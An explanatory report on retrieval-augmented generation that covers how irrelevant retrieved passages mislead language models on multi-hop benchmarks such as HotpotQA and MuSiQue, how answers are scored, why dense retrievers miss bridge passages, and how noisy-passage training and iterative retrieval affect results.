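# How distracting retrieved passages mislead language models on multi-hop questions, and what training with noisy passages changes

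## How a language model answers a question from retrieved passages

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds passages that seem relevant to a question, a program adds them to a language model's input along with the question, and the model writes an answer. The model can therefore use documents outside its training data, such as a company's internal manuals or last week's news. However, the search system may return a passage that looks relevant but doesn't help answer the question, and such a passage can lead the model to a wrong answer.

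*Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a retrieved passage misleading a model. When asked who plays Jason on the television series General Hospital, Llama-2-13B answers correctly without retrieved passages. It answers incorrectly when its input includes a search result about Jason Gerhardt, an actor known for playing a character called Cooper. This report covers passages like this one, which an ordinary search system returns by mistake, not attacks in which someone writes text to mislead the model.

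### Memory in the weights, memory in an index

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token based on the text so far. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, or parameters, which in a large model are billions of numbers adjusted by training on a vast body of text. Training also encodes facts in the weights, so a model whose training text often mentioned a town may answer questions about the town without a document. The facts it can recall this way are its parametric knowledge. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) tests this knowledge with closed-book question answering, in which the model receives only the question and must answer from its parameters.

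*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which gave the method its name, points out that the memory in a model's weights is hard to extend or revise, offers little insight into where an answer came from, and produces "hallucinations", fluent statements that are false. Even very large models also cannot memorize every rare fact. Lewis and colleagues added a second memory outside the weights, a searchable index of text that people can read and can replace when the world changes. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, 2026) describes this arrangement as widely adopted.

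### A question that needs two facts

One question in the dataset HotpotQA is "Oxley Highway ends at a coastal town that had how many inhabitants in June ..." Reaching the dataset's answer, 45,698, requires two facts. The Oxley Highway, a road in New South Wales, Australia, ends at Port Macquarie, and Port Macquarie had that many inhabitants in June 2016.

This is a multi-hop question, meaning that its answer needs facts from at least two passages. The town is the bridge entity, which links the two facts but is not named in the question. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, explain the term with a question about the birth date of Radiohead's singer and songwriter. To look up the date, a reader must first work out that the man is Thom Yorke. One strategy they suggest is to split such a question into consecutive simpler ones. Here that gives "Where does the Oxley Highway end?" and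 then "How many inhabitants did Port Macquarie have in June 2016?" The second question can't be written without the answer to the first, so a mistake about the town gives the wrong number too.

The dataset also marks the passages a reader needs for the correct answer, called gold passages. There are usually two, but a single web page can state both facts, as did one of the passages that Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023) retrieved for this question in *RA-DIT*. Port Macquarie has grown, to an estimated 51,965 people in 2023, so a passage about the right town can easily give the wrong number if it uses a figure from a different year.

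### From the question to the answer

Before anyone asks a question, a program cuts the document collection into passages, often called "chunks". Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. Lin and colleagues used 399 million passages of at most 200 words, from Wikipedia and general web pages. Longer passages are also common, and *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) gives 100 to 1,000 tokens as the typical range.

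Next comes the retriever, the part that chooses passages. Older retrievers match keywords. A dense retriever turns texts into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and compares those. In the design that Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, made standard, one neural network $E_Q$ encodes questions and another, $E_P$, encodes passages, each into 768 numbers. The score of a passage $p$ for a question $q$ is the dot product of the two vectors:

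$$\text{sim}(q,p) = E_Q(q) \cdot E_P(p)$$

The dot product multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the results, so it is large when the two point the same way. Many systems use cosine similarity, which is the dot product after scaling every vector to length one. Training moves a question's vector towards that of a passage that answers it and away from those of other passages. This lets the system match on meaning as well as on keywords. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of a question about the "bad guy" in The Lord of the Rings, which a keyword search would have trouble connecting to a useful passage that uses the word "villain".

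The system can compute every passage vector in advance, because the passage encoder never sees the question. At question time it encodes only the question and looks up the nearest passage vectors, which makes searching millions of passages fast. However, it must compress each passage into a single vector before receiving any question.

The retriever then returns the $k$ passages with the highest scores, where $k$ may be anything from a handful to a hundred. The score measures similarity, and although training ties similarity to usefulness, nothing at question time checks whether a passage holds the answer. The retriever also always returns $k$ passages, so if the collection has nothing on the Oxley Highway, it still returns the $k$ nearest texts, perhaps about other highways. A distracting passage is one that does not help answer the question but raises the chance of a wrong answer. Researchers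 often compare it with a random passage, which they draw without regard to the question, usually from the search results for a different question.

A program then builds the prompt, the full text that goes into the answering model. In the simplest version, from Lin and colleagues, the prompt consists of the word "Background", the passage, the question and a cue for the answer, in that order. Other prompts add instructions. The sample in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) numbers the passages and includes instructions to use only the context and to say so when it is not enough. The prompt in *Assessing "Implicit" Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (Shen, Blloshmi and colleagues, 2024) includes a warning that the retrieved text may not help and an instruction for the model to use its own knowledge in that case. Declining to answer (abstention) and answering from memory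 both have drawbacks.

With several passages there are two ways to proceed. The common one is to paste them all into one prompt. Lin and colleagues instead make one prompt per passage, run the model on each, and average the resulting probabilities, giving more weight to passages with higher retrieval scores:

$$p(a \mid q, C) = \sum_{c \in C} p_R(c \mid q)\; p(a \mid c \circ q)$$

Here $a$ is an answer, $C$ is the set of retrieved passages, $c \circ q$ means passage $c$ followed by the question, and $p_R(c \mid q)$ is the passage's weight. The weights are the retrieval scores, rescaled to be positive and add up to one. Suppose three passages have weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first is distracting and leads the model to give a wrong number a probability of 0.6. The second contains the correct answer, 45,698, and the model gives that answer a probability of 0.9 when it reads the passage. If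 the other contributions are negligible, the wrong number ends up with 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and the correct one with 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The system answers wrongly, even though the model gave the correct answer a high probability from the second passage, because the retriever gave the distracting passage more weight.

Separate prompts have another drawback for multi-hop questions. If one passage says where the highway ends and another gives the town's population, no single run of the model receives both. Putting all the passages in one prompt avoids this problem but mixes the distracting passages with the useful ones.

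In the last step, the model predicts the answer token by token from the whole prompt, as it would any other text. Both the passages and the model's weights influence every token. The basic pipeline has no separate stage for deciding whether to trust a passage, so the model has to ignore a misleading one within the same computation that produces the answer.

### What fine-tuning adds

After its main training, called pre-training, a language model continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Fine-tuning is a second, much shorter round of training that starts from the pre-trained weights. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a supervised form, which uses pairs of an input $x$ and a desired output $y$ and adjusts the weights to make $y$ more probable given $x$. Training reduces the loss, $-\log p(y \mid x)$, counted over the output tokens only. The loss is about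 0.1 when the model gives the desired output a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 when that probability is 0.01.

Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on inputs written as plain-language instructions. Wei, Bosma and colleagues introduced the term in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021). They took more than 60 existing datasets for tasks such as translation, sentiment analysis and question answering, and rewrote the examples as requests, for instance to say whether a film review is positive or negative. They hoped that a model trained on many kinds of request would learn to follow instructions in general, including for tasks it hadn't been trained on.

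Conventional instruction tuning adds no retrieved passages to these examples. That leaves a gap between training and use, and Yoran and colleagues think some brittleness is only to be expected from a model that has never trained on retrieved text. Retrieval-augmented instruction tuning tries to close the gap. In Lin and colleagues' version the retriever fetches several passages for each training instruction, and each passage yields its own training example, with the passage in front of the instruction and the same correct output behind it. The loss becomes

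$$-\sum_i \sum_j \log p(y_i \mid c_{ij} \circ x_i)$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the $j$-th passage for the $i$-th instruction. The retriever makes mistakes here as well, so some of these passages are useless, and that is deliberate. Suppose a training question resembles the one about the Oxley Highway and the retriever returns a passage about some other road. The desired output is still the correct number. The passage cannot supply it, so the model can reduce its loss only by producing the number from its weights in spite of the passage. Lin and colleagues argue that a model trained this way learns to ignore misleading passages and lean on its parametric knowledge. The argument assumes that the weights hold the fact to begin with.

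### Retrieval robustness

Such training aims for retrieval robustness, which Yoran and colleagues define as a model performing better when a retrieved passage is relevant and no worse when it is irrelevant. Both conditions are needed, because a model that ignored every passage would meet the second but gain nothing from retrieval.

Shen and colleagues turn this into a formula for the ideal model. Write $a^*$ for the correct answer, $c$ for the retrieved text and $p(a \mid q)$ for the probabilities the model assigns to answers when it sees the question alone. Then

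$$p_{\text{robust}}(a \mid q, c) = \begin{cases} \delta(a - a^*) & \text{if } a^* \in c \\ p(a \mid q) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The symbol $\delta(a - a^*)$ puts all the probability on the correct answer. The condition $a^* \in c$ means that a reader could derive the correct answer from the retrieved text, even if the answer does not appear there word for word. If the retrieved text says that the Oxley Highway ends at Port Macquarie and that the town had 45,698 inhabitants in June 2016, the ideal model answers 45,698 with certainty. If the text covers only another road, the ideal model answers as it would with no passage.

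A model that answers as if it had no passage can still be wrong. If it would have guessed 30,000 without a passage, the formula requires it to guess 30,000 with one. The formula rules out only the harm a passage causes, and measuring that harm always requires a second run without any passage for comparison.

The formula fits multi-hop questions badly when the retriever finds only some of the needed passages. Suppose it finds the passage about the highway but misses the one about the population. The answer does not follow from the retrieved text, so under the formula's second line the ideal model should discard that text. But a model might have the population of Port Macquarie stored in its weights and not the fact that the highway ends there. For that model, the highway passage supplies the missing fact, and discarding it turns a right answer into a wrong one. Yoran and colleagues' looser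 wording fits this case better because it requires only that relevant text should help.

Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, built a measurable version for passages that a real retriever returns, as opposed to text that researchers construct to mislead. A robust model, on their account, does at least as well with passages as without, does no worse when it gets more of them, and gives equally good answers whatever their order. They measure the first condition with a no-degradation rate:

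$$\text{NDR} = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{q} \sum_{k} \sum_{o} \mathbb{1}\left[ f(q,k,o) \ge f(q,0) \right]$$

Here $f(q,k,o)$ is the score of the model's answer to question $q$ with $k$ passages in order $o$, and $f(q,0)$ is the score of its answer with no passages. The bracket is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise, and $Z$ is the number of combinations. A rate of 1 means that passages never made an answer worse. A model that gets every question wrong with and without passages also has a rate of 1, so the rate means little without the model's accuracy.

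## What HotpotQA and similar tests measure

Researchers often test models on multi-hop questions with HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. Each dataset contains questions, reference answers and Wikipedia paragraphs, and labels the paragraphs needed to answer each question as gold. Researchers can use these labels to control which passages a model receives, and so find out whether a wrong answer came from a missing fact, a misleading passage or a failure to combine the facts.

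### HotpotQA

Yang and colleagues started from the links between Wikipedia articles. When the opening paragraph of one article links to another, the subject of the second article can often serve as a bridge entity. They showed crowd workers both opening paragraphs and asked for a question that required both. About a quarter of the time, they instead chose two paragraphs about items from a hand-made list of similar things, which gave comparison questions such as whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams. The workers also marked the sentences they had relied on, called supporting facts.

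HotpotQA has 112,779 questions. Questions that its creators' own model answered confidently went into the training set, so the development and test sets contain only questions that were hard in 2018. Researchers can score a model on the test sets only by submitting it to a leaderboard, so those who need to inspect the passages tend to use the 7,405 development questions, as *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (2020) does.

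HotpotQA has two settings. In the "distractor" setting, the model receives ten paragraphs in random order. Two are gold, and the other eight are the top results of a keyword search for the question. In the "fullwiki" setting, the system must search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, more than five million. The model in the HotpotQA paper did much worse in this setting, which the paper attributes mostly to the search failing to find both gold paragraphs.

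HotpotQA's "distractors" are paragraphs that share words with the question. Nobody checked whether they make a wrong answer more likely, so many may not be distracting in the sense used here. A dense retriever might also return quite different paragraphs.

### 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue

Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, criticized HotpotQA because its supporting facts show which sentences matter but not how they connect, and because many of its questions don't need two hops. They generated the questions in their own dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, from templates and from Wikidata, a database that stores facts as triples such as (John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter; father; John Cecil, 6th Earl of Exeter). Two "father" triples in a row give the question "Who is the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl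 of Exeter?", and the triples record the reasoning path. For a bridge question, their program checks that the first paragraph names the bridge entity but not the answer. The distractors describe the same type of thing as the gold paragraphs, so a question about a person comes with paragraphs about other people.

The method has costs. In a sample of 100 questions, the authors found eight where the Wikipedia text did not support the Wikidata fact. The templates also leave patterns that a model can learn. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, trained a model that received the paragraphs without the question. It scored 50.1 out of 100 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, against 18.4 on HotpotQA and 3.4 on their own dataset. (These are token F1 scores, which measure word overlap with the reference answer.)

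Trivedi and colleagues built MuSiQue to make every hop necessary. They took single-hop questions from existing datasets and chained them wherever the answer to one appears in the next. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" They dropped a pair if a trained model could usually answer the second question with the first answer blanked out, or the first question without any paragraph. Only 26.5% of the second questions passed this filter. The final 24,814 questions have two to four hops and come with 20 paragraphs each.

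The distractors were gold paragraphs from other questions. When distractors came from all of Wikipedia instead, a model that never saw the question could pick out most of the gold paragraphs, apparently because they looked different from the rest. When the distractors were other questions' gold paragraphs, it could pick out none.

### Four conditions that separate the causes of error

Suppose a model answers 100 questions like the one about the Oxley Highway, each under four conditions:

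| Condition | Passages in the prompt | Correct answers (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | None | 30 |
| Gold only | The two about the highway and the town | 85 |
| Gold plus distractors | Those two and eight others | 70 |
| Distractors only | The eight others | 22 |

The question-only score shows what the model can recall or guess. Adding the evidence raises the score from 30 to 85. Distraction can't explain the 15 questions the model still gets wrong with only the gold passages. Either the model failed to combine the two facts, or the reference answer or the scoring is faulty. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (Zhang, Meng and Collier, 2026) uses the gold-only score as a ceiling in this way.

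The drop from 85 to 70 is the effect of distracting passages when all the evidence is present. *Bactrainus* (Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2025) reports a drop of 17 to 21 points on HotpotQA for two Llama 3.1 models. Its clean condition contained only the supporting sentences, so part of that drop may come from the other sentences in the gold paragraphs. Eight extra passages also make the prompt longer and change the positions of the gold passages. Replacing the extra passages with random ones of the same length shows how much of the drop comes from length alone.

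The fall from 30 to 22 is purely harm, since the passages contained nothing useful. It is also a net figure, so the model might have lost twelve answers it knew and gained four by luck. A careful study therefore counts changes question by question.

Without these controls, the cause of an error is hard to identify. *PRISM* (2025) reports that its system had retrieved every gold passage for about 53% of the MuSiQue answers scored as wrong. Some of these errors may come from faulty reasoning and some from distraction. Others may be correct answers worded differently, because only exact matches counted as correct.

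### Four ways to score an answer

Exact match gives 1 if the answer and the reference are identical after a program has lowercased both and removed punctuation, extra spaces and the words "a", "an" and "the". Token F1 gives partial credit. If $c$ is the number of words the two share, precision $P$ is $c$ divided by the number of words in the answer, recall $R$ is $c$ divided by the number in the reference, and

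$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Substring match scores an answer 1 if it contains the reference answer. A second language model can also grade the answer as right or wrong, given the question and the reference answer.

One HotpotQA question, which Min, Wallace and colleagues discuss in a 2019 paper on shortcuts, concerns a nature reserve in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It asks what people used to call the animal that the reserve protects. The animal is the bonobo, and the reference answer is "pygmy chimpanzee". Five possible answers score as follows, with the verdict of a careful judge in the last column:

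| Answer | Exact match | Token F1 | Substring | Careful judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pygmy chimpanzee. | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | right |
| It was formerly called the pygmy chimpanzee | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | right |
| Common chimpanzee | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | wrong |
| Dwarf chimpanzee | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | debatable |
| The passages do not say whether it was the pygmy chimpanzee | 0 | 0.36 | 1 | wrong |

Token F1 gives the same score to a correct answer written as a sentence and to the name of a different species. Substring match marks a refusal to answer as correct. Whether "dwarf chimpanzee" should count as correct is debatable, because the gold paragraph lists it as an old, less common name.

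The wordiness of answers alone can change scores a lot. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) reports that changing only the answering prompt moved one model's F1 by 34 points on LoCoMo, a test about long conversations. The effect should be smaller on HotpotQA, where the reference answers are a few words long, but it can still be very large for exact match. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025), the largest gap between exact-match scores and a judge's scores was 81.9 points, for Mixtral 8x7B on HotpotQA.

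Judge scores can also be unreliable. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) omits them because the judge marked between 11% and 65% of abstentions as correct, depending on the system. This is a serious problem in research on distraction, where models often respond "I don't know" to useless passages. Rescoring the same 50 answers twenty times also gave accuracies from 0.30 to 0.38.

Differences between conditions seem more reliable than the scores themselves, but only if the wording of the answers stays similar across conditions. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that systems score 4.1 points lower by token F1, and 3.8 points lower by a judge, when a question is spread over several turns. A model that writes full sentences from memory but copies short phrases from passages will gain on exact match even if it learns nothing from the passages.

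### Shortcuts

The bonobo question looks like a two-hop question, but only one of its ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a reader can go straight to that paragraph without learning what the reserve protects. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) tested how common this is using a version of BERT, an early language model, that reads each paragraph separately and so can't connect two of them. This model scored 67 F1 in the distractor setting, close to the best systems of the time. People did nearly as well on bridge questions with one gold paragraph hidden (82 F1) as with all ten paragraphs (87 F1).

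Min and colleagues sorted 100 bridge questions by hand. Only 27 needed two hops, while 35 were easy because the distractors were weak and 26 contained details a reader could ignore. Yang and colleagues had estimated that one paragraph was enough for about 6% of questions. They checked whether one of the two gold paragraphs held the answer, but didn't consider what a reader could rule out by looking at the other eight paragraphs.

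Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, found that 26 of 50 bridge questions had word-matching shortcuts. One question asks what Kasper Schmeichel's father was voted to be by the football statistics body IFFHS in 1992. Only one paragraph mentions such a vote, so a model can find the answer without identifying the father. When Jiang and Bansal added altered paragraphs that contained a second, wrong match, a standard model's exact-match score fell from 42 to 27.

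Even with stronger distractors, a model can improve its score without learning to connect paragraphs. Min and colleagues chose new distractors likely to mislead their single-paragraph model, and its score fell from 67 to 47. Retraining it on similar distractors raised the score to 60. The model still couldn't connect two paragraphs, so it must have learned to recognize the new distractors in some other way. The same could be true of any model that improves after training on difficult passages.

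MuSiQue reduced this kind of shortcut. Trivedi and colleagues trained a single-paragraph model on equal numbers of questions from each dataset, and it scored 65 on HotpotQA, 60 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 32 on MuSiQue.

### Answers from memory

A model may also know the answer already. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) tested two models on 3,869 benchmark questions without passages. A DeepSeek model got 36.7% exactly right and Qwen3-32B got 18.6%. The paper attributes DeepSeek's score to overlap between its training data and the benchmarks, and uses Qwen for its experiments. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) argues that a model with broad knowledge can know the facts even if it never saw the questions, and that the usual checks for leaked test data will miss this.

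Guessing also raises the question-only score. About 31% of the answers in 2WikiMultiHopQA are "yes" or "no", so a model that picks between the two at random gets about half of those right.

Dropping every question that the model answers correctly without passages, the simplest remedy, works poorly for studying distraction because those are the questions on which a bad passage can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Jenkins, Korlakai Vinayak and Hu (2026), in *GRASP*, keep all the questions and weight them. They ask the model each question several times without passages, and a question it gets right a fraction $r$ of the time has weight $-\log_2 r$. A question it gets right half the time has weight 1, one it gets right an eighth of the time has weight 3, and one it always gets right has weight 0.

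Another remedy is to use invented facts, which is why Zhang and colleagues include NeoQA, a dataset about fictional events. *MemoReason* (2026) points out a weakness in several such tests. If the invented questions differ from the real ones in other ways, a lower score may only mean that the invented questions are harder.

### "Distractors" that contain the answer

Gold labels record the paragraphs that the question's author used. Another paragraph may contain the same fact without a label, in which case the distractors-only condition still includes some of the evidence. Jiang and Bansal looked for HotpotQA distractors that contained all the evidence and found none, since a Wikipedia article about one subject rarely goes into detail about another. Unlabeled evidence is more likely in larger collections. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) describes pooling the paragraphs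 of 300 HotpotQA questions without removing duplicates. In such a pool, a copy of a gold paragraph can count as a wrong result because it came with a different question.

Searching the distractors for the answer catches some that support it, but this doesn't work when the answer is "yes", and a year such as 1974 may turn up by coincidence. Trivedi and colleagues used a more thorough version for the unanswerable questions in MuSiQue. They gave each question an unanswerable twin with the same wording and made sure that the answer to one hop appeared in none of the twin's paragraphs. One of them checked 50 questions by hand and agreed with the label on whether the question was answerable in 45 cases.

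### What HotpotQA is still good for

In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested whether current models need the gold evidence. They took questions that DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max had answered correctly, and removed the evidence for one hop at a time. This made only 16.6% of the correct answers wrong on HotpotQA, 17.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 27.4% on MuSiQue. The filters of 2021 therefore no longer guarantee that a model uses every hop. Removing a similar amount of background text barely changed accuracy. When Tao and colleagues rewrote MuSiQue questions with invented names and added complete but wrong chains of facts, removing the evidence for one hop made 94.4% of correct answers wrong.

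A high HotpotQA score is therefore weak evidence of multi-hop reasoning. The dataset is still useful for comparing conditions on the same questions, because its passages are labelled and the model's memory is the same in every condition. These comparisons probably underestimate how much distracting passages reduce accuracy, since a model that has memorized the answer, or can find it by elimination, is less likely to be misled.

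## Why dense retrievers miss the passages a multi-hop question needs

A dense retriever ranks passages by a single number, the dot product

$$s(q,c) = E_q(q) \cdot E_d(c)$$

of the question's vector and the passage's vector. Nothing else enters the score. In particular, a passage's score does not depend on what the retriever has already found, which matters a great deal when the second fact is identifiable only through the first.

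### One vector for two facts

The encoder must turn the question about the Oxley Highway into one vector, using only the question's words as input. Those words refer to the highway, a coastal town, a number of inhabitants and a date, but they don't include "Port Macquarie". The encoder might have learned to associate the highway with Port Macquarie, but nothing in its design ensures this.

A toy version shows the effect. Suppose vectors had three numbers instead of hundreds. The first measures how much a text concerns things called Oxley, the second how much it concerns population figures, and the third how much it concerns Port Macquarie. The original question gets the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0). The follow-up question, "How many inhabitants did Port Macquarie have in June 2016?", gets (0, 0.6, 0.8). Four invented passages then score as follows:

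| Passage | Vector | Original question | Follow-up question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A motorway in a different Oxley | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Port Macquarie's population, with a mention of the highway | (0.48, 0.60, 0.64) | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| The route of the Oxley Highway | (0.80, 0, 0.60) | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Port Macquarie's population, without the highway | (0, 0.60, 0.80) | 0.36 | 1.00 |

The last passage states the missing fact but ranks below all the others for the original question, while the useless motorway passage ranks first. Nearly two thirds of the last passage's score on the follow-up question (0.64 of 1.00) comes from the name of the town, for which the original question's vector has a zero.

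The actual ranking was similar. The passage that Lin and colleagues' retriever ranked first, with a weight of 0.25, was a record of a parliamentary debate about the Ipswich Motorway, in the Queensland electorate of Oxley. It concerns a major road and includes a date in 2016 and many numbers. The second passage, with a weight of 0.15, came from a page advertising post offices for sale in New South Wales, and it happened to give both the end of the highway and the population. Lin and colleagues observed that most of the passages retrieved for HotpotQA questions contained nothing helpful.

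*DeFT-RAG* (Kang and Li, 2026) gives another example, a question about where Greyhound buses leave from in the city where the performer of Darlings formed. Darlings is an album by Kevin Drew, whose band formed in Toronto, so the answer is the Toronto Coach Terminal. A search with the question returned passages about greyhound dogs, a model of Greyhound coach and a person named Darling. Dense retrievers are prone to returning passages like these, which lie close to the question but do not answer it. *LLM-Oriented Information Retrieval* (Dai, Rao and colleagues, 2026) calls them "near misses".

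### Questions that name both entities

Comparison questions mostly avoid this problem. For example, "Which of Person A or Person B was born earlier?" contains both names, so its vector lies near both gold passages. In contrast, "What nationality is the director of Film X?" does not name the director, so its vector may not lie near the passage about the director.

*Regime-Conditional Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) compared two ways of searching for the second gold passage on 2WikiMultiHopQA, using either the question's vector or the vector of the first gold passage. It scored each by the chance that the second gold passage outranks another candidate. Searching with the question was better by 0.65 for comparison questions, while searching with the first gold passage was better by 0.11 for compositional questions like the one about the director. Most of that passage's value came from the one sentence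 that links the film to its director, and removing that sentence cut performance by 9 to 14 points.

This suggests adding the linking sentence $b$ to the search:

$$(1-\alpha)\, E_q(q) \cdot E_d(c) + \alpha\, E_q(b) \cdot E_d(c)$$

With $\alpha = 0.25$ and a small classifier to decide which questions need the extra term, Bacellar raised the share of second gold passages ranked in the top five from 84.2% to 89.8% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 64.4% to 69.6% on MuSiQue. The gain on HotpotQA, about one point, could be chance. *BridgeRAG* (2026) extends the idea by replacing $s(q,c)$ with a score $s(q,b,c)$ that a model assigns after reading the question, the first passage and the candidate together. Both methods need the first search to succeed, and Bacellar tested only questions where it did.

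### How often the second passage is missing

Dury (2026), in *Association ≠ Similarity*, searched a pool of 66,581 passages for the 7,405 HotpotQA development questions. The retriever placed 83.1% of the gold passages in its top five, but each question needs two gold passages, and for 2,359 questions (32%) at least one was missing from the top five. In the 50 of these questions that Dury inspected, the first gold passage typically ranked near the top, while the second, about the bridge entity, ranked anywhere from 6th to 90th. On MuSiQue, which has longer chains, only 38.7% of gold passages reached the top five.

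In *StratRAG* (2026), a system that combined keyword and dense search also retrieved fewer of the gold passages for bridge questions than for comparison questions. Its top two results included 67% of the gold passages for bridge questions and 88% for comparison questions, although the test had only 17 comparison questions.

Retrieving more passages finds more of the gold ones but also adds passages that are not gold. Going from five to twenty passages raised Dury's HotpotQA figure to 91.3%, so some gold passages were still missing, and at least 18 of the 20 retrieved were not gold. Kang and Li measured how the extra passages affect answers, using 92 MuSiQue questions that a single search can answer. Going from five to ten passages raised the share of questions with all the gold passages from 62% to 88%, but accuracy rose only from 62% to 63%. Accuracy was 79% when they kept only the gold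 passages from the ten, so the other passages cancelled nearly all of the benefit of the additional evidence.

Keyword matching does not help much either. When Dury rescored the top 100 passages using BM25, a standard keyword formula, the HotpotQA figure rose by less than a point. Keyword search has the same problem, because the question does not contain the name.

Dury tried to fix this by training a small network on pairs of passages that are gold for the same question, so that it could promote passages that belong together even if they are not similar. This raised the HotpotQA figure from 83.1% to 91.6%, but the training pairs included those of the test questions. Without those pairs the gain disappeared, and on MuSiQue the network made retrieval worse. It had apparently learned which passages go together in one collection, but not how to find a bridge entity. It may still be useful for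 searching a fixed collection where such pairs are available.

### Better retrievers

Even so, the choice of retriever matters. Lin and colleagues gave LLaMA 65B ten passages per question from each of three dense retrievers, all searching the same 399 million passages. The prompt included five worked examples. The exact-match scores on HotpotQA were:

| Retriever | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 23.8 |
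| Contriever | 32.4 |
| Contriever-MSMARCO | 38.7 |
| DRAGON+ | 40.8 |

Contriever learned without labelled questions. Contriever-MSMARCO is Contriever trained further on MS MARCO, a large set of search questions, and DRAGON+ is a stronger retriever trained on a large amount of artificially expanded data. Switching from the worst retriever to the best raised the score by 8.4 points, about as much as adding the worst retriever to a model that had none.

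DRAGON+ scored 39.4 with one passage and 40.8 with either three or ten, so most of the score came from the first passage. This is odd for a dataset whose questions supposedly need two passages each. Part of the reason must be that Lin and colleagues ran the model on each passage separately, so it could never combine two. Shortcuts in HotpotQA probably explain some of it too, as does the kind of luck that produced the post office page.

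The retriever's scores don't separate the passages that helped from those that harmed. A better retriever returns fewer wrong passages, but the ones it does return may be more misleading because they resemble the question more closely.

### Tuning the retriever to the answering model

If similarity is a poor guide to usefulness, one could train the retriever on usefulness directly. Lin and colleagues did this by letting the answering model grade the passages. For a training input $x$ with correct output $y$, the retriever fetches ten passages, and the model computes the probability of $y$ with each one in its prompt. These probabilities become a target distribution over the passages:

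$$p_{LSR}(c \mid x,y) = \frac{\exp\left(p_{LM}(y \mid c \circ x)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{c'} \exp\left(p_{LM}(y \mid c' \circ x)/\tau\right)}$$

LSR stands for LM-supervised retrieval. The constant $\tau$ was 0.01, which makes the target very sharp. If the correct output has a probability of 0.52 with one passage and 0.50 with another, the first passage gets a target weight $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as large.

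Training then moves the retriever's own weights $p_R$, the rescaled scores, towards this target by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_R \,\|\, p_{LSR}) = \sum_c p_R(c \mid x) \log \frac{p_R(c \mid x)}{p_{LSR}(c \mid x,y)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two agree and large when the retriever puts a lot of weight on a passage that contributed little to the answer, such as the one about the Ipswich Motorway. Lin and colleagues updated only the question encoder, so the 399 million passage vectors could stay as they were.

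Tuning raised the average over nine tasks from 57.4 to 58.0. It did not raise HotpotQA:

| Training data for the retriever | HotpotQA (%) |
|---|---|
| None (DRAGON+ as it was) | 41.5 |
| Questions and instructions with answers | 36.5 |
| Plain text, both encoders updated | 37.5 |
| Plain text, question encoder only | 41.1 |
| 95% plain text, 5% questions and instructions | 41.2 |

For plain text, the first 50 tokens of a passage served as the input and the last 50 as the output. A second comparison, run slightly differently, gave 41.6 before tuning the retriever and 41.4 after. When the answering model was also fine-tuned, the tuned retriever scored 42.0 and the untuned one 41.2. Lin and colleagues scored at most 2,500 questions per task, so each score has a standard error of about one point, and the differences between the first and last rows are too small to mean much. The five-point loss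 from training on questions and instructions alone is less likely to be noise.

One likely reason for the lack of progress is that the model scores each passage alone. A passage saying that the Oxley Highway ends at Port Macquarie will barely raise the probability of the answer, 45,698, unless the model has already learned the town's population. The training target therefore gives this passage almost no credit, even though it is half of the evidence. After training, the retriever also still uses one vector per question, which does not include what the first search found.

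### Searching again after each answer

Iterative retrieval works around the rule by changing the query. The system searches, answers a first sub-question, and includes that answer in the next query. In the toy example, the follow-up question about Port Macquarie moves the needed passage from last place to first. Two well-known versions are IRCoT, in which each new sentence of the model's reasoning becomes the next query, and Self-Ask, in which the model writes explicit follow-up questions.

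Kang and Li counted how often the model received every gold passage for a MuSiQue question:

| System | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops | Words of passages per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search, five passages | 46% | 7% | 1% | 870 |
| IRCoT | 76% | 37% | 7% | 780 |
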